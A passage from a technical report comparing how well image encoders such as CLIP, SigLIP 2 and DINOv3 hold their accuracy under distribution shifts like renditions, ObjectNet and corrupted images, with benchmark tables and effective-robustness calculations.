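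| ALIGN | EfficientNet-L2, 480M, 289 | 1.8 billion, private | Softmax | 76.4 | 70.1 | 92.2 | – | 75.8 | – |
| LiT, public data | ViT-L/16, 303M, – | 25 million, YFCC and Conceptual Captions | Softmax, frozen encoder | 75.7 | 66.6 | 60.4 | – | 37.8 | 54.5 |
| LiT, private data | ViT-g/14, 1,000M, – | 4 billion, private | Softmax, frozen encoder | 85.2 | 79.8 | 94.9 | – | 81.8 | 82.5 |
| EVA-CLIP | ViT-B/16, 86M, 224 | About 2 billion, public | Softmax | 74.7 | 67.0 | 82.5 | 57.7 | 54.1 | 62.3 |
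| EVA-CLIP | ViT-L/14, 303M, 224 | About 2 billion, public | Softmax | 79.8 | 72.9 | 92.7 | 68.1 | 76.1 | 75.3 |
| SigLIP | ViT-B/16, 86M, 224 | WebLI, English | Sigmoid | 76.2 | 69.6 | – | – | – | 70.7 |
| SigLIP | ViT-L/16, 303M, 256 | WebLI, English | Sigmoid | 80.5 | 74.2 | – | – | – | 77.9 |
| SigLIP | ViT-So/14, 400M, 384 | WebLI, English | Sigmoid | 83.2 | 77.2 | – | – | – | 82.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | ViT-B/16, 86M, 224 | WebLI, 12 billion texts | Sigmoid and others | 78.2 | 71.4 | – | – | – | 73.6 |
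| SigLIP 2 | ViT-L/16, 303M, 256 | WebLI, 12 billion texts | Sigmoid and others | 82.5 | 76.8 | – | – | – | 83.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | ViT-g/16, 1,000M, 384 | WebLI, 12 billion texts | Sigmoid and others | 85.0 | 79.8 | – | – | – | 88.0 |

Small differences between rows mean little, because the teams did not all test in the same way. SigLIP's comparison lists the CLIP model from the first row at 76.6% on ImageNet, 72.0% on ImageNetV2 and 70.9% on ObjectNet. Differences of up to about two points can therefore come from the test procedure alone.

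These models differ little in ρ on ImageNetV2. It is between 4.3 and 5.7 points for every row except the public version of LiT, which has 2.8, measured against the line that Recht and colleagues published. The models differ much more on the other test sets, but the SigLIP and SigLIP 2 rows have no scores on renditions, where captions should matter most.

### Image encoders that never learned from captions

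The private version of LiT scores 94.9% on ImageNet-R, more than CLIP or ALIGN, although its image encoder learned only from JFT labels. An image encoder therefore does not need to learn from captions to support a classifier that is very accurate on renditions. Compared with CLIP, this model makes 38% fewer errors on ImageNet, 54% fewer on ImageNet-R and 37% fewer on ObjectNet, but only 20% fewer on ImageNet-A.

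This is better evidence about JFT than the fine-tuned ResNet-101, which showed no robustness, because the encoder here was not trained on the standard ImageNet before the test. When Google's researchers fine-tuned the same ViT-g/14 on ImageNet instead of adding a text encoder, it scored 70.5% on ObjectNet, 12 points lower. JFT training can apparently produce a good deal of robustness that fine-tuning then hides.

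The text encoder still learned from 4 billion captions. Some must have come with drawings, which would help it find an embedding for "dog" that suits both drawings and photographs. But it could only do so if the frozen image encoder's embeddings of drawn and photographed dogs already had something in common.

The public version of LiT shows that contrastive image-text training alone is not enough to match CLIP's robustness. It comes within half a point of CLIP on ImageNet but trails by 28.5 points on ImageNet-R, 39.4 on ImageNet-A and 17.8 on ObjectNet. Both models are zero-shot classifiers trained with the softmax loss. The most obvious difference is that LiT's image encoder learned from the full ImageNet and CLIP's from a broad collection of web images. The public LiT also had far fewer captions, which may have left its text encoder weaker, though it can still name ordinary photographs.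 LiT is still much more robust than a ResNet-50 with the same ImageNet accuracy, which scores 36.1% on ImageNet-R and 26.5% on ObjectNet. The larger training set, the transformer or the text classifier could each explain part of that lead.

Zhai and colleagues isolated the effect of the encoder's starting point by training LiT-style models on the same 4 billion pairs. The model with a frozen, pretrained encoder scored 70.1% on ImageNet and 61.7% on ImageNetV2. The scores were 57.2% and 50.2% when the pretrained encoder was also trained on the captions, and 50.6% and 43.3% when the encoder started from random weights. The models differ greatly in accuracy but probably not in robustness. A logit curve that matches Recht and colleagues' line at 70% and 80% gives ρ values of 4.1, 5.0 and 3.9 points, respectively, which are the same within sampling error. The comparison covers only ImageNetV2,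 the mildest of the five shifts.

Freezing the encoder helped even though it raised the contrastive loss on the training captions. It lowered the loss on COCO's captions, which the model had not seen. Training the encoder on the training captions made it more specialised to them and less useful elsewhere.

How the encoder was trained before freezing can also distort the in-distribution score. In another experiment, LiT attached text encoders to several ViT-B/16 encoders, including one trained on ImageNet with labels and one trained on the same images without labels, using DINO. The encoder trained with labels had higher zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet (64.3% vs. 55.5%) but matched fewer COCO images to the right caption (25.4% vs. 33.4%). Labels from the reference dataset raise accuracy on that dataset in particular, which tends to lower ρ.

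EVA-CLIP's first stage seems to improve accuracy on ordinary and shifted images together. OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, which started from random weights and learned from about as many public pairs, scores 70.2% on ImageNet, 62.3% on ImageNetV2 and 56.0% on ObjectNet. EVA-CLIP's ViT-B/16 scores 4.5, 4.7 and 6.3 points higher. Raising SigLIP's resolution from 224 to 512 pixels similarly adds 3.0, 3.4 and 4.1 points. In both cases, each point gained on ImageNet comes with about 1.4 on ObjectNet, so EVA-CLIP's better start appears to raise accuracy along the same trend already set by models trained on public web data. At the larger size, EVA-CLIP scores within a point of MetaCLIP's ViT-L/14, which had no such first stage.

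### The loss on the same captions

With large batches, the sigmoid loss gives about the same ordinary accuracy as the softmax loss. Zhai and colleagues trained SigLIP and a softmax version with the same architecture on the same English pairs from WebLI. SigLIP was better in batches below about 32,000 pairs, and the gap closed as batches grew. SigLIP scored highest at 32,000 pairs, while the softmax version scored highest at 98,000 but did not beat SigLIP's best score. The two losses also performed about equally in large batches when the team used LiT's captions and frozen ViT-g encoder.

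These experiments would be the cleanest test of the loss if they included shifted images, but the team measured only ImageNet accuracy and retrieval. Their paper does describe the sigmoid loss as more robust, but to errors in the training data. When they replaced some training images with noise, scrambled some captions or shuffled some pairs, the sigmoid models kept an advantage over the softmax models. A model can have this kind of robustness without being any more accurate on shifted images such as sketches.

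### Equal ImageNet accuracy, different images

ALIGN uses the same loss and prompts as CLIP. The two models are within 0.2 points of each other on ImageNet and tied on ImageNetV2, but ALIGN leads by 3.3 points on ImageNet-R and trails by 1.4 on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-R is large enough that sampling error cannot explain ALIGN's lead. ALIGN's lightly filtered web images may include more renditions than CLIP's training data, though nobody outside the two companies can count them. The image encoders also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training data.

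A much larger gap separates SigLIP from DFN, a CLIP-style model whose developers selected web pairs with a filter fine-tuned partly on ImageNet. With a ViT-B/16 at 224 pixels, both score 76.2% on ImageNet and they are 1.3 points apart on ImageNetV2, but on ObjectNet SigLIP scores 70.7% and DFN 63.2%. Two larger models, DFN's ViT-L/14 and SigLIP's 400-million-parameter encoder, both score 82.2% on ImageNet at 224 pixels and are almost level on ImageNetV2, but SigLIP leads on ObjectNet by 80.5% to 74.8%.

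SigLIP and DFN differ in both data and loss, but the loss is less likely to be the cause. OpenAI's CLIP uses the same softmax loss as DFN, and its ViT-L/14 at 224 pixels scores 75.5% on ImageNet and 69.9% on ObjectNet, close to SigLIP's ViT-B/16 and well above DFN's. DFN's filter is a more likely cause, because choosing pairs that resemble ImageNet would raise ImageNet accuracy more than accuracy on oddly placed objects, as retrieving ImageNet-like photographs did for DINOv3.

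A model can also be more accurate than another but have lower effective robustness. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, measured the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 at 66.9% on ImageNet, 77.8% on ImageNet-R and 49.4% on ImageNet-A. EVA-CLIP's ViT-B/16 is 7.8 points better on ImageNet but only 4.7 points better on each of the other two. By contrast, EVA-CLIP's larger model improves on its smaller one by 5.1 points on ImageNet, 10.2 on ImageNet-R and 22.0 on ImageNet-A. EVA-CLIP therefore has lower effective robustness than CLIP on both sets. If EVA-CLIP's first training stage raises accuracy without changing effective robustness, the main remaining explanation is that OpenAI's private images prepare a model for difficult photographs better than the public ones do. Other differences between the two training procedures could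 also contribute.

### What changed between CLIP and SigLIP 2

From CLIP's largest model to SigLIP 2's, ObjectNet accuracy rose by 17.1 points, from 70.9% in SigLIP's comparison to 88.0%. Some of the models released in between make it possible to divide up this gain, at least roughly:

- From CLIP's ViT-L to SigLIP's, ObjectNet accuracy rises by 10.0 points and ImageNet accuracy by 5.5. The encoders are about the same size and divide an image into the same number of patches. The images, the loss and the length of training all changed. SigLIP saw more than 40 billion examples and CLIP 12.8 billion.
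- From SigLIP's ViT-L to SigLIP 2's, at the same resolution, the gains are 3.5 points on ObjectNet and 1.0 on ImageNet. The new losses arrived together with the multilingual pairs and the new filters.
- From SigLIP 2's ViT-L to its ViT-g, the gains are 3.6 and 1.9 points. The main change is the encoder's size, from 303 million to a billion parameters.

More than half of the improvement therefore came in the step that changed the most things at once. The controlled comparison on WebLI suggests that the loss contributed little, so the remaining candidates are the images and the longer training. No published pair of models separates their effects.

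SigLIP 2 improved on SigLIP's ObjectNet accuracy by slightly more than its higher ImageNet accuracy predicts. Within SigLIP, moving from the ViT-B to the ViT-L at 256 pixels added 1.7 points on ObjectNet for each point on ImageNet. At that rate, SigLIP 2's ViT-L should have gained 3.5 points on ObjectNet over SigLIP's at the same resolution, but it gained 5.1. The 400-million-parameter version exceeded its prediction by 1.5 points at 384 pixels. The ViT-B fell one point short, perhaps because its extra training on selected examples helped most with ordinary photographs.

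Image-only losses could explain the extra gain in the larger models. Shi and colleagues also found that SLIP, which adds SimCLR's objective to CLIP's, was more robust than CLIP. More geographically varied images could explain the gain equally well, since ObjectNet consists of images of household objects in unfamiliar surroundings. To tell these explanations apart, Google would have to train SigLIP 2 on SigLIP's data, or SigLIP on SigLIP 2's.

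### Words written on objects

Models trained to match images with text can also respond to text inside the image. Wang and colleagues built a test set by choosing a wrong class at random for each ImageNet validation image and printing its name in eight places on the image. They compared CLIP models with ordinary ImageNet classifiers of the same architecture. The ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 68.7%, while that of CLIP's ResNet-50 fell from 59.9% to 22.6%. CLIP's network chose the printed class for 40% of the images, compared with 0.03% for the ordinary network. The lettering hides part of the image from both networks, so this can explain only a small part of CLIP's drop.

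The ranking reverses on natural shifts. CLIP's ResNet-50 scores 60.5% on ImageNet-R and the ordinary ResNet-50 scores 35.1%, even though CLIP's has lower ImageNet accuracy. CLIP's weakness to text in images probably comes from training on captions. A caption often repeats words that appear in the image, such as the name on a shop sign, so a model that reads those words can find the right caption more easily.

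In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in CLIP but much less of it in SigLIP 2. They tested 22 image-text models, including these two and versions of CLIP fine-tuned to resist tiny, deliberate changes to pixels. The tests included ImageNet-A, ImageNet pictures with misleading text added by computer, and 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading labels attached. SigLIP 2 did best on nearly all the tests.

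The hardest test for CLIP used generated pictures of ten kinds of animal. A search program evolved prompts such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day" over eight generations, keeping those whose pictures a classifier most often misclassified. CLIP's accuracy on these pictures was about 38%. The program also used CLIP to check that each picture matched its animal's name, so this figure is not independent of how the test was built and should be treated with some caution.

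The versions of CLIP fine-tuned to resist pixel changes did worse than plain CLIP on natural images, scoring 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on the objects with misleading labels. Training a model to resist one kind of change evidently does not make it resist others, and can even make it less resistant to them.

Jia and colleagues also switched off single attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which patches influence each other, to find the source of the errors. Switching off some heads changed CLIP's accuracy on pictures with misleading text by more than 15 points, so a few heads seem to account for much of its response to lettering. No head in SigLIP 2 had such a strong effect. The team suggests that more varied or more carefully targeted training data made SigLIP 2 robust, but did not test this. They also compared accuracy rather than effective robustness, so SigLIP 2's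 higher accuracy on ordinary pictures may explain part of its lead.

### Noise, blur and other computer-made changes

CLIP's advantage over ImageNet classifiers largely disappears on images altered by software. Wang and colleagues used ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, simulated weather and compression to ImageNet photographs, and Stylized ImageNet, which replaces the photographs' textures with those of paintings. CLIP models scored an average of 11.8 points lower than ordinary classifiers of the same architecture across such changes and several deliberate attacks.

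CLIP's deficit does not establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that it is less robust. The CLIP models in their study start 15.7 points behind the ordinary classifiers on unaltered ImageNet photographs, so they do not lose more accuracy than those classifiers when the images are changed. Wang and colleagues themselves report that effective robustness is comparable. The ordinary ViT-B/16 in the comparison may also have had an advantage. Its 84.2% on ImageNet is well above the 79% to 81% usual for this architecture when it is trained only on the standard training set, so it had probably seen more images.

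Noise hurt a CLIP model more than a label-trained model with about the same ImageNet accuracy. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) tested 1,174 models on ImageNet images with added random noise. The accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16, fine-tuned on ImageNet, fell from 85.3% to 67.1%. A ViT-B/16 pretrained on the labels of the full ImageNet and fine-tuned in the same way fell from 85.1% to 74.5%.

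Much of the gap turned out to have nothing to do with captions. Before an image enters a network, software subtracts a fixed mean μ from each colour channel and divides by a fixed standard deviation σ. If noise η has been added to the image x, the network receives

(x + η − μ) / σ = (x − μ) / σ + η / σ

so a smaller σ makes the noise larger. CLIP's values of σ are about 0.26 to 0.28, while many supervised transformers use 0.5. The noise that reaches CLIP's encoder can therefore be up to 1.9 times as strong. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's original CLIP encoder on photographs of cats and dogs, switching to 0.5 raised its accuracy on noisy images from 70.2% to 77.3%.

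The supervised encoder trained on the full ImageNet scored 92.6% in the same test, so the constants explain only part of the difference. A masked autoencoder, which learned from images alone, scored 75.2% with the same constants, slightly below CLIP, so captions are not the obvious explanation for the rest.

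## Comparing the families with the same classifier on top

Most published scores for CLIP and its successors are zero-shot, whereas researchers usually trained JFT, Instagram and self-supervised models on ImageNet labels before testing them. A gap between the two groups may therefore come from those labels rather than the pre-training. Putting the same kind of classifier on every encoder removes that difference. However, this requires training on ImageNet labels, which lowers the effective robustness of encoders that started with a lot of it.

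### How ImageNet labels reduce effective robustness

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) measured effective robustness repeatedly during fine-tuning. Models pre-trained on large datasets had effective robustness partway through, but had lost it by the time training converged. While they had it, they correctly classified about 10% of the images that no other model in a large collection got right. The effect was stronger when the pre-training dataset was larger, more varied or harder. The loss is not always complete, since the Instagram networks in Taori and colleagues' collection kept some effective robustness after fine-tuning.

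CLIP can lose robustness even when its encoder doesn't change. Radford and colleagues froze their largest image encoder and replaced its zero-shot classifier with a linear probe trained on ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 76.2% to 85.4% on ImageNet and by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, but it fell on the other four shifted sets. The drop was smallest on ImageNet-A (1.9 points) and largest on ImageNet-R (4.7 points), while sketches cost the probe 2.8 points and ObjectNet's photographs 3.8.

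CLIP's accuracy on ImageNetV2 rose, but its effective robustness there (ρ) fell from 5.7 points to 1.3. On the line that Recht and colleagues published, a 9.2-point gain on ImageNet corresponds to a 10.2-point gain on ImageNetV2, and CLIP gained less than that.

The embeddings stayed the same, so they still contained whatever CLIP had learned about sketches, but the probe made less use of it. A probe fitted to ImageNet photographs gives weight to any feature that helps classify them, which may include backgrounds and other cues that fail elsewhere. Radford and colleagues raised this possibility but had no confident answer.

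### One encoder with two classifiers

Dehghani and colleagues (2023) tested ViT-22B, their 22-billion-parameter encoder trained on JFT labels, with both kinds of classifier. With a linear probe, it scored 89.5% on ImageNet and 74.3% on ObjectNet. With a text encoder trained by the LiT method to match the same frozen network, it scored 85.9% on ImageNet and 87.6% on ObjectNet. The text classifier was 3.6 points worse on ImageNet but made about half as many errors on ObjectNet.

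The results of Siméoni and colleagues allow the same comparison for four encoders with about 300 million parameters each. SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder came with text encoders, while researchers trained one each for DINOv2 and DINOv3 afterwards. They kept the image encoder frozen and added two small trainable layers on top of it. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Encoder | ImageNet-R, linear probe | ImageNet-R, text classifier | ObjectNet, linear probe | ObjectNet, text classifier |
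|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B | 94.3 | 96.0 | 74.3 | 87.6 |
| Perception Encoder ViT-L | 87.7 | 95.0 | 74.9 | 82.2 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-L | 89.2 | 95.7 | 75.0 | 78.2 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 79.1 | 88.8 | 64.7 | 74.5 |
| DINOv3 ViT-L | 88.1 | 93.0 | 74.8 | 80.5 |

The text classifier did better in every case, even though the four smaller encoders received less detailed images in that test (576 patches instead of 1,024). For DINOv2 the difference is about 10 points on both test sets, which is more than the gap between DINOv2 and OpenCLIP on ImageNet-R when both had linear probes. Comparing one family's zero-shot scores with another's probe scores could therefore produce a large gap between two equally good encoders.

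The ObjectNet figures need some caution because a text classifier can use ObjectNet's own class names, while a probe is limited to ImageNet's, and teams prepare the test in different ways. Siméoni and colleagues measured 78.2% for SigLIP 2's ViT-L, but Tschannen and colleagues had reported 83.0% for a lower-resolution version. Some of ViT-22B's 13-point gain may also come from the test procedure.

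An encoder trained on images alone can evidently support a zero-shot classifier about as accurate under distribution shift as a good image-text model. With the text classifier, DINOv3's ViT-L scores 82.3% on ImageNet, 93.0% on ImageNet-R and 85.4% on ImageNet-A. An EVA-CLIP encoder of the same size, which learned from captions, scores 80.4%, 93.0% and 82.7%.

Captions may still give a small advantage on renditions. With the text classifier, SigLIP 2 leads DINOv3 by 2.7 points on ImageNet-R but by only 0.9 on ImageNet. However, SigLIP 2's two encoders were trained together, while DINOv3's text encoder was trained to match an image encoder that was already finished.

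### Twelve encoders with linear probes

The DINOv3 paper has the widest comparison with linear probes. Siméoni and colleagues trained a linear layer on each of nine frozen encoders, using the ImageNet training set for ten epochs. They tried 15 learning rates and two strengths of weight decay, and kept the combination with the highest ImageNet validation accuracy, so the shifted test sets did not influence the choice. Every encoder received 1,024 patches per image, so images were 448 pixels wide for encoders with 14-pixel patches and 512 pixels wide for those with 16-pixel patches.

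The table also includes three JFT models, whose scores Dehghani and colleagues obtained under a somewhat different protocol. Siméoni and colleagues warn that these rows are not directly comparable with the rest. The other nine encoders have the same scores in the preprint and the April 2026 journal version.

ReaL is a newer set of labels for the ImageNet validation images that accepts several answers when an image shows several things. The last column is an error measure for ImageNet-C, a set of images with computer-generated noise, blur and similar changes, so lower values are better. The other columns give accuracy in percent. AM-RADIO was trained to imitate several other encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2.

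| Encoder, parameters | Learned from | ImageNet | ReaL | V2 | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet | C, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G, 1.8 billion | JFT labels | 89.0 | 90.6 | 81.3 | 91.7 | – | 78.8 | 69.6 | – |
| ViT-e, 3.9 billion | JFT labels | 89.3 | 90.7 | 82.5 | 94.3 | – | 81.6 | 71.5 | – |
| ViT-22B, 22 billion | JFT labels | 89.5 | 90.9 | 83.2 | 94.3 | – | 83.8 | 74.3 | – |
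| AM-RADIO, 1.1 billion | Other encoders | 88.0 | 90.3 | 80.2 | 83.8 | 67.1 | 81.3 | 68.4 | 27.1 |
| Perception Encoder, 1.9 billion | Captions | 89.3 | 90.4 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 80.2 | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2, 1 billion | Captions | 89.1 | 90.5 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 | 30.0 |
| AIMv2, 3 billion | Captions and images | 87.9 | 89.7 | 79.5 | 82.3 | 67.1 | 74.5 | 69.0 | 29.5 |
| EVA-CLIP, 18 billion | Captions | 87.9 | 89.5 | 79.3 | 85.2 | 64.0 | 81.6 | 71.9 | 33.0 |
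| Web-DINO, 7 billion | Images | 85.9 | 88.6 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 71.6 | 69.7 | 31.2 |
| Franca, 1.1 billion | Images | 84.8 | 89.2 | 75.3 | 67.6 | 49.5 | 56.5 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| DINOv2, 1.1 billion | Images | 87.3 | 89.9 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 24.1 |
| DINOv3, 6.7 billion | Images | 88.4 | 90.4 | 81.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 19.6 |

DINOv3 comes close to the best image-text encoders on all five shifted sets. It trails SigLIP 2 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-R and 0.5 on ImageNet-Sketch, leads it by 2.3 on ImageNet-A, and matches it on ObjectNet. Perception Encoder beats DINOv3 on all five, but by at most 2.1 points.

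DINOv2 clearly trailed on renditions. DINOv3 scores 10.0 points higher than DINOv2 on ImageNet-R and 5.9 higher on ImageNet-Sketch, but only 1.1 higher on ImageNet. Training without text therefore did not make DINOv2's lag inevitable.

This counts against Ruan and colleagues' argument for captions, which predicts that image-text models keep an advantage on ImageNet-R even under a linear probe. SigLIP 2 still leads by 1.1 points, but its higher ImageNet accuracy could explain that. The evidence is weakened because DINOv3's developers chose part of its training set for resemblance to selected datasets. They also trained it on ImageNet, but this is unlikely to explain a high score on ImageNet-R because ImageNet contains few renditions.

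The type of training predicts these scores poorly. On ImageNet-R, the image-only encoders score from 67.6% to 91.1%, and the four trained on captions score from 82.3% to 92.2%. The JFT models do very well on renditions and rather badly on ObjectNet, where ViT-22B trails SigLIP 2 by 4.3 points. The difference in protocol could explain some of that gap, and ViT-22B did far better on ObjectNet with a text classifier, so the encoder is probably not the cause.

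### Comparing encoders with the same ImageNet accuracy

The paper gives no effective robustness figures for these classifiers. Taori and colleagues' baseline would be unreliable here because every encoder in the table is more accurate on ImageNet than their best standard model.

Comparing two models with equal ImageNet accuracy avoids the problem, because any difference in their OOD accuracy is then a difference in ρ. AIMv2 and EVA-CLIP both score 87.9%. EVA-CLIP is ahead by 2.9 points on ImageNet-R, 7.1 on ImageNet-A and 2.9 on ObjectNet, while AIMv2 is ahead by 3.1 on ImageNet-Sketch. Neither encoder is more robust on all four datasets, and their order reverses even between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain renditions.

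A similar argument works when the model with lower ImageNet accuracy scores higher under shift. DINOv3 is 0.7 points behind SigLIP 2 on ImageNet and 2.3 ahead on ImageNet-A, so its ρ on ImageNet-A is higher for any baseline that rises with ImageNet accuracy. Web-DINO is 1.4 points behind DINOv2 on ImageNet but 3.3 ahead on ObjectNet. The two share a training method, and Web-DINO's images came from the web and were not selected to resemble ImageNet. This agrees with the DINOv3 team's test of selection methods, in which choosing ImageNet-like images raised ImageNet accuracy much more than ObjectNet accuracy. However, Web-DINO is also about six times larger than DINOv2, and it does much worse on ImageNet-A.

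### The loss on ImageNet-Sketch in logits

Because ImageNet-Sketch keeps all 1,000 classes, its scores can be set directly against ImageNet accuracy on the logit scale:

loss = logit(acc_ImageNet) − logit(acc_Sketch)

DINOv3's accuracy in logits falls by 1.12, from logit(0.884) = ln(0.884 / 0.116) = 2.03 on ImageNet to logit(0.713) = ln(0.713 / 0.287) = 0.91 on sketches. It gets 7.6 ImageNet images right for each one it gets wrong, and 2.5 sketches right for each one it gets wrong, so the odds fall by a factor of e^1.12, or about 3.1.

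| Encoder | Logit, ImageNet | Logit, ImageNet-Sketch | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 2.03 | 0.91 | 1.12 |
| SigLIP 2 | 2.10 | 0.93 | 1.17 |
| Perception Encoder | 2.12 | 0.94 | 1.18 |
| Web-DINO | 1.81 | 0.58 | 1.23 |
| AIMv2 | 1.98 | 0.71 | 1.27 |
| AM-RADIO | 1.99 | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| DINOv2 | 1.93 | 0.64 | 1.29 |
| EVA-CLIP | 1.98 | 0.58 | 1.41 |
| Franca | 1.72 | −0.02 | 1.74 |

These losses were calculated for this report from the accuracies that Siméoni and colleagues published. They do not measure effective robustness, which requires a baseline fitted to ordinary models. The two measures are guaranteed to give the same ranking only if that baseline has a slope of 1 on the logit scale. If the slope is steeper, ordinary models also lose less as they become more accurate, so the baseline would partly account for a strong encoder's small loss.

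Some of the ranking holds for almost any plausible slope a. DINOv3 has a higher ρ than SigLIP 2 if a is above 0.35, although the difference is small and sampling error could explain much of it. Franca would match DINOv3 only if a were about 3. The comparison of Web-DINO with DINOv2 is less certain. Web-DINO is more robust on ImageNet-Sketch if a is above about 0.5, but on ImageNet-R only if a is above 2.7. The ImageNet-R threshold is rougher because that set has only 200 classes, while the table gives ImageNet accuracy on all 1,000.

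Image-only encoders have both the smallest and the largest loss here, with the image-text encoders in between. Franca and Web-DINO both learned from lightly filtered web images by closely related methods, but Web-DINO scores 14.5 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch and 1.1 points higher on ImageNet. It has six times as many parameters and trained on over three times as many images. Training a smaller self-supervised model on varied web images does not seem to guarantee robustness to sketches.

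### Size, resolution and ImageNet images

A common classifier makes the encoders easier to compare, but they still differ in several ways at once.

The most obvious difference is size, since DINOv3 has almost seven times as many parameters as SigLIP 2. Size alone is not enough, because EVA-CLIP has 18 billion parameters and does not lead the table. Siméoni and colleagues distilled the large DINOv3 model into smaller ones and compared them with other encoders of similar size. Among encoders with about 86 million parameters, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 both score 89.3% on ReaL, but SigLIP 2 leads by 80.6% to 76.7% on ImageNet-R and by 66.9% to 64.1% on ObjectNet. At 300 million parameters, its lead shrinks to 1.1 points on ImageNet-R and 0.2 points on ObjectNet. DINOv3's near-tie with the image-text encoders therefore depends partly on scale. The comparison at matched sizes is still not fully fair,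 because the small DINOv3 models learned from a teacher with 6.7 billion parameters.

One comparison holds the architecture constant. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network that its original developers trained on the labels of the full ImageNet, and Siméoni and colleagues distilled DINOv3 into the same architecture. For the largest version, at 256 pixels, the label-trained network scores slightly higher on ReaL (89.6% to 88.9%), but the distilled network scores higher on ImageNet-R (81.3% to 58.4%) and ObjectNet (59.3% to 55.0%). Because the architecture is the same, the distilled network's advantage must come from its teacher, its training images or both, and neither involved captions. The advantage is about five times larger on ImageNet-R's renditions than on ObjectNet's unusual photographs, which fits the view that ImageNet mainly lacks variety in style.

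**The amount of training** favours the image-text encoders. DINOv3 trained on about 4.1 billion images in its main training stage, counting repeats, while the largest Perception Encoder trained on 86 billion image-text pairs. The counts are not equivalent, because DINOv3's training used ten crops of every image, but its high scores clearly do not come from training on more images.

**Resolution** affects OOD accuracy more than ImageNet accuracy. Oquab and colleagues reported 86.5% on ImageNet and 75.9% on ImageNet-A for the largest DINOv2 model. In the newer comparison, which uses higher-resolution images, DINOv2 scores 87.3% and 81.7%, though differences in the probe may account for part of the change. Using 1,024 patches for every encoder is fair in terms of computation, but it can penalise an encoder trained on smaller images. In an extreme example, the label-trained ConvNeXt's accuracy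 on ImageNet-R falls from 58.4% to 46.6% when the image width doubles from 256 to 512 pixels.

ImageNet images made up a tenth of DINOv3's training batches. This probably raised its ImageNet accuracy more than its accuracy under shift, so it should have made DINOv3 look less robust relative to its ImageNet accuracy. SigLIP 2's web images are further from ImageNet, and Shi and colleagues showed that using ImageNet alone as the baseline overstates the robustness of such models. Both effects put DINOv3 at a disadvantage, which makes its small loss on sketches more impressive. Its absolute scores on the shifted sets are harder to interpret. ImageNetV2 closely resembles ImageNet, so DINOv3's 81.4% there may be partly due to its extra passes through the ImageNet training set.

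**The selection of images** differs too. Nobody has trained an image-text model on DINOv3's images, or DINOv3 on SigLIP 2's. The table can therefore show that an encoder trained without captions is about as accurate as one trained with them, but not how well either would have done on the other's data.

The effects of pre-training and fine-tuning are also hard to separate in object detection, where a model must draw a box around each object as well as name it. Siméoni and colleagues do report effective robustness (ρ) for this task, using COCO-O, a test set with the same classes as COCO and six kinds of shifted image. Their published figures imply that ρ is a model's COCO-O score minus about 0.45 times its COCO score. DINOv3 scores 65.6 on COCO and 66.4 on COCO-O, which gives a ρ of 36.8. Three systems built on EVA-02 and a version of Perception Encoder have a ρ between 34.3 and 34.7. But their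 developers fine-tuned those encoders for detection, while DINOv3 stayed frozen with a small detector on top. Fine-tuning lowered effective robustness in classification, so DINOv3's two-point lead may come from the freezing and not from its training.

### Corrupted images and photographs of photographs

DINOv3 has its clearest lead on ImageNet-C. The measure in that column adds up a model's errors for each type of corruption c over five levels of severity s, and divides by the errors of AlexNet, the early convolutional network:

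CE_c = Σ_s E_{s,c} / Σ_s E_{s,c}(AlexNet)

The reported figure is the average over 15 types of corruption, times 100. DINOv3's 19.6 means it makes about a fifth as many errors as AlexNet. SigLIP 2 makes about 50% more errors than DINOv3, although it is more accurate on unaltered ImageNet photographs.

The results do not support crediting low error to image-only training, although such training teaches an encoder to give compatible outputs for blurred and recoloured copies of a picture. Web-DINO learned by DINOv2's method but has an error of 31.2, worse than SigLIP 2, and Franca has the highest error at 40.0. Perception Encoder, which learned from captions, has the second-lowest at 22.7. DINOv2 and DINOv3 both trained on ImageNet photographs and on images selected to resemble them, which may help because the test consists of altered ImageNet photographs. Franca's largest model and Web-DINO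 had no such selection. This explanation fits the four image-only encoders but is untested, and Perception Encoder's low error must have some other cause.

Corruption error is also a weak predictor of accuracy on sketches or unusual photographs. EVA-CLIP has a higher corruption error than Web-DINO but is 9.6 points better on ImageNet-R.

Corruptions may be more informative about changes in how a camera captures an image. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 44 classifiers on rephotographed versions of 1,000 ImageNet images. Other researchers had displayed the images on a screen or printed them, then photographed them under many settings. Wei, Zhang and colleagues tried to predict each model's accuracy on the milder recaptures from its accuracy on ordinary images. For groups of models left out of the fitting, adding accuracy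 and confidence on corrupted images reduced the average prediction error by 2.2 percentage points for screens and 3.6 for prints.

Their work also shows what an accuracy figure can hide. Let h be the share of images that a model classifies correctly before a change and wrongly after it, and r the share that goes the other way. The fall in accuracy is

acc_before − acc_after = h − r

A model that gets 12% of images newly wrong and 4% newly right loses 8 points of accuracy, the same as a model that gets 8% newly wrong and none newly right. The first model's answers switch between right and wrong on twice as many images, but neither the ImageNet-C column nor ρ would show this difference.

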